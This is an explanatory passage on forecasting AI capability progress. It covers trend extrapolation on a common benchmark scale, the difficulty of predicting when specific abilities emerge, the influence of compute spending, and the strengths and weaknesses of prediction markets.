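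Extending a trend requires no theory about obstacles. Ho and colleagues built a long trend by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one two units below it scores 12%. Because the benchmarks overlap, the researchers could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

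The researchers then found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because it fell just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. An important change of method therefore moved overall progress only slightly off the existing trend. That is encouraging for forecasters who extrapolate, but it is one test over one year, on a scale that didn't exist in 2024.

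Extrapolating the trend looks less reliable over a longer period. When Ho and colleagues allowed the slope of their trend line to change, they found that it rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who kept to the earlier slope would have fallen behind by about a third of a unit each year, roughly a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The evidence for this change is not conclusive, because their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

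Forecasters also can't tell from an overall trend when a particular ability will arrive. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. A model's average error on text is predictable, but any single task makes up only a tiny part of that average. In one family of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when size roughly doubled to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Researchers dispute how much such jumps depend on scoring, but forecasting them is difficult either way. When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, Ho and colleagues' method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, so it would predict success later than it actually comes.

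The trend also depends on spending. Ganguli and colleagues say that predictable gains make large models a safer investment, which helps explain why developers keep building them. Ho and colleagues warn that progress could fall below the trend if computing power grows more slowly, or rise above it if AI systems help with AI research.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites combine many people's judgements into a probability that something will happen by a given date. In Alexander's bet, users of prediction markets gave a 62% chance that an image model would satisfy the outside grader in 2023, and Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters. The best model got two prompts out of five. People who expected rapid progress were overconfident in this case even about the next twelve months, though the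 result depended partly on how strict the grader was, and one wrong forecast doesn't discredit a method.

Markets have more serious problems with distant events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that bettors must tie up their money until the question resolves, and that a rich participant can move the price when few people are trading. People with a stake in AI companies may want to influence the price. Markets also tend to define human-level AI narrowly. Narrow definitions are easier to satisfy, so markets probably give earlier dates than surveys that use broader ones. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of discussion.

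A forecaster can use each method for what it does best, taking the overall pace from trends, the likely exceptions from experts, and short-term probabilities from markets with clear rules. The combined forecast should still cover a wide range of outcomes. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years. He would also not be surprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways.
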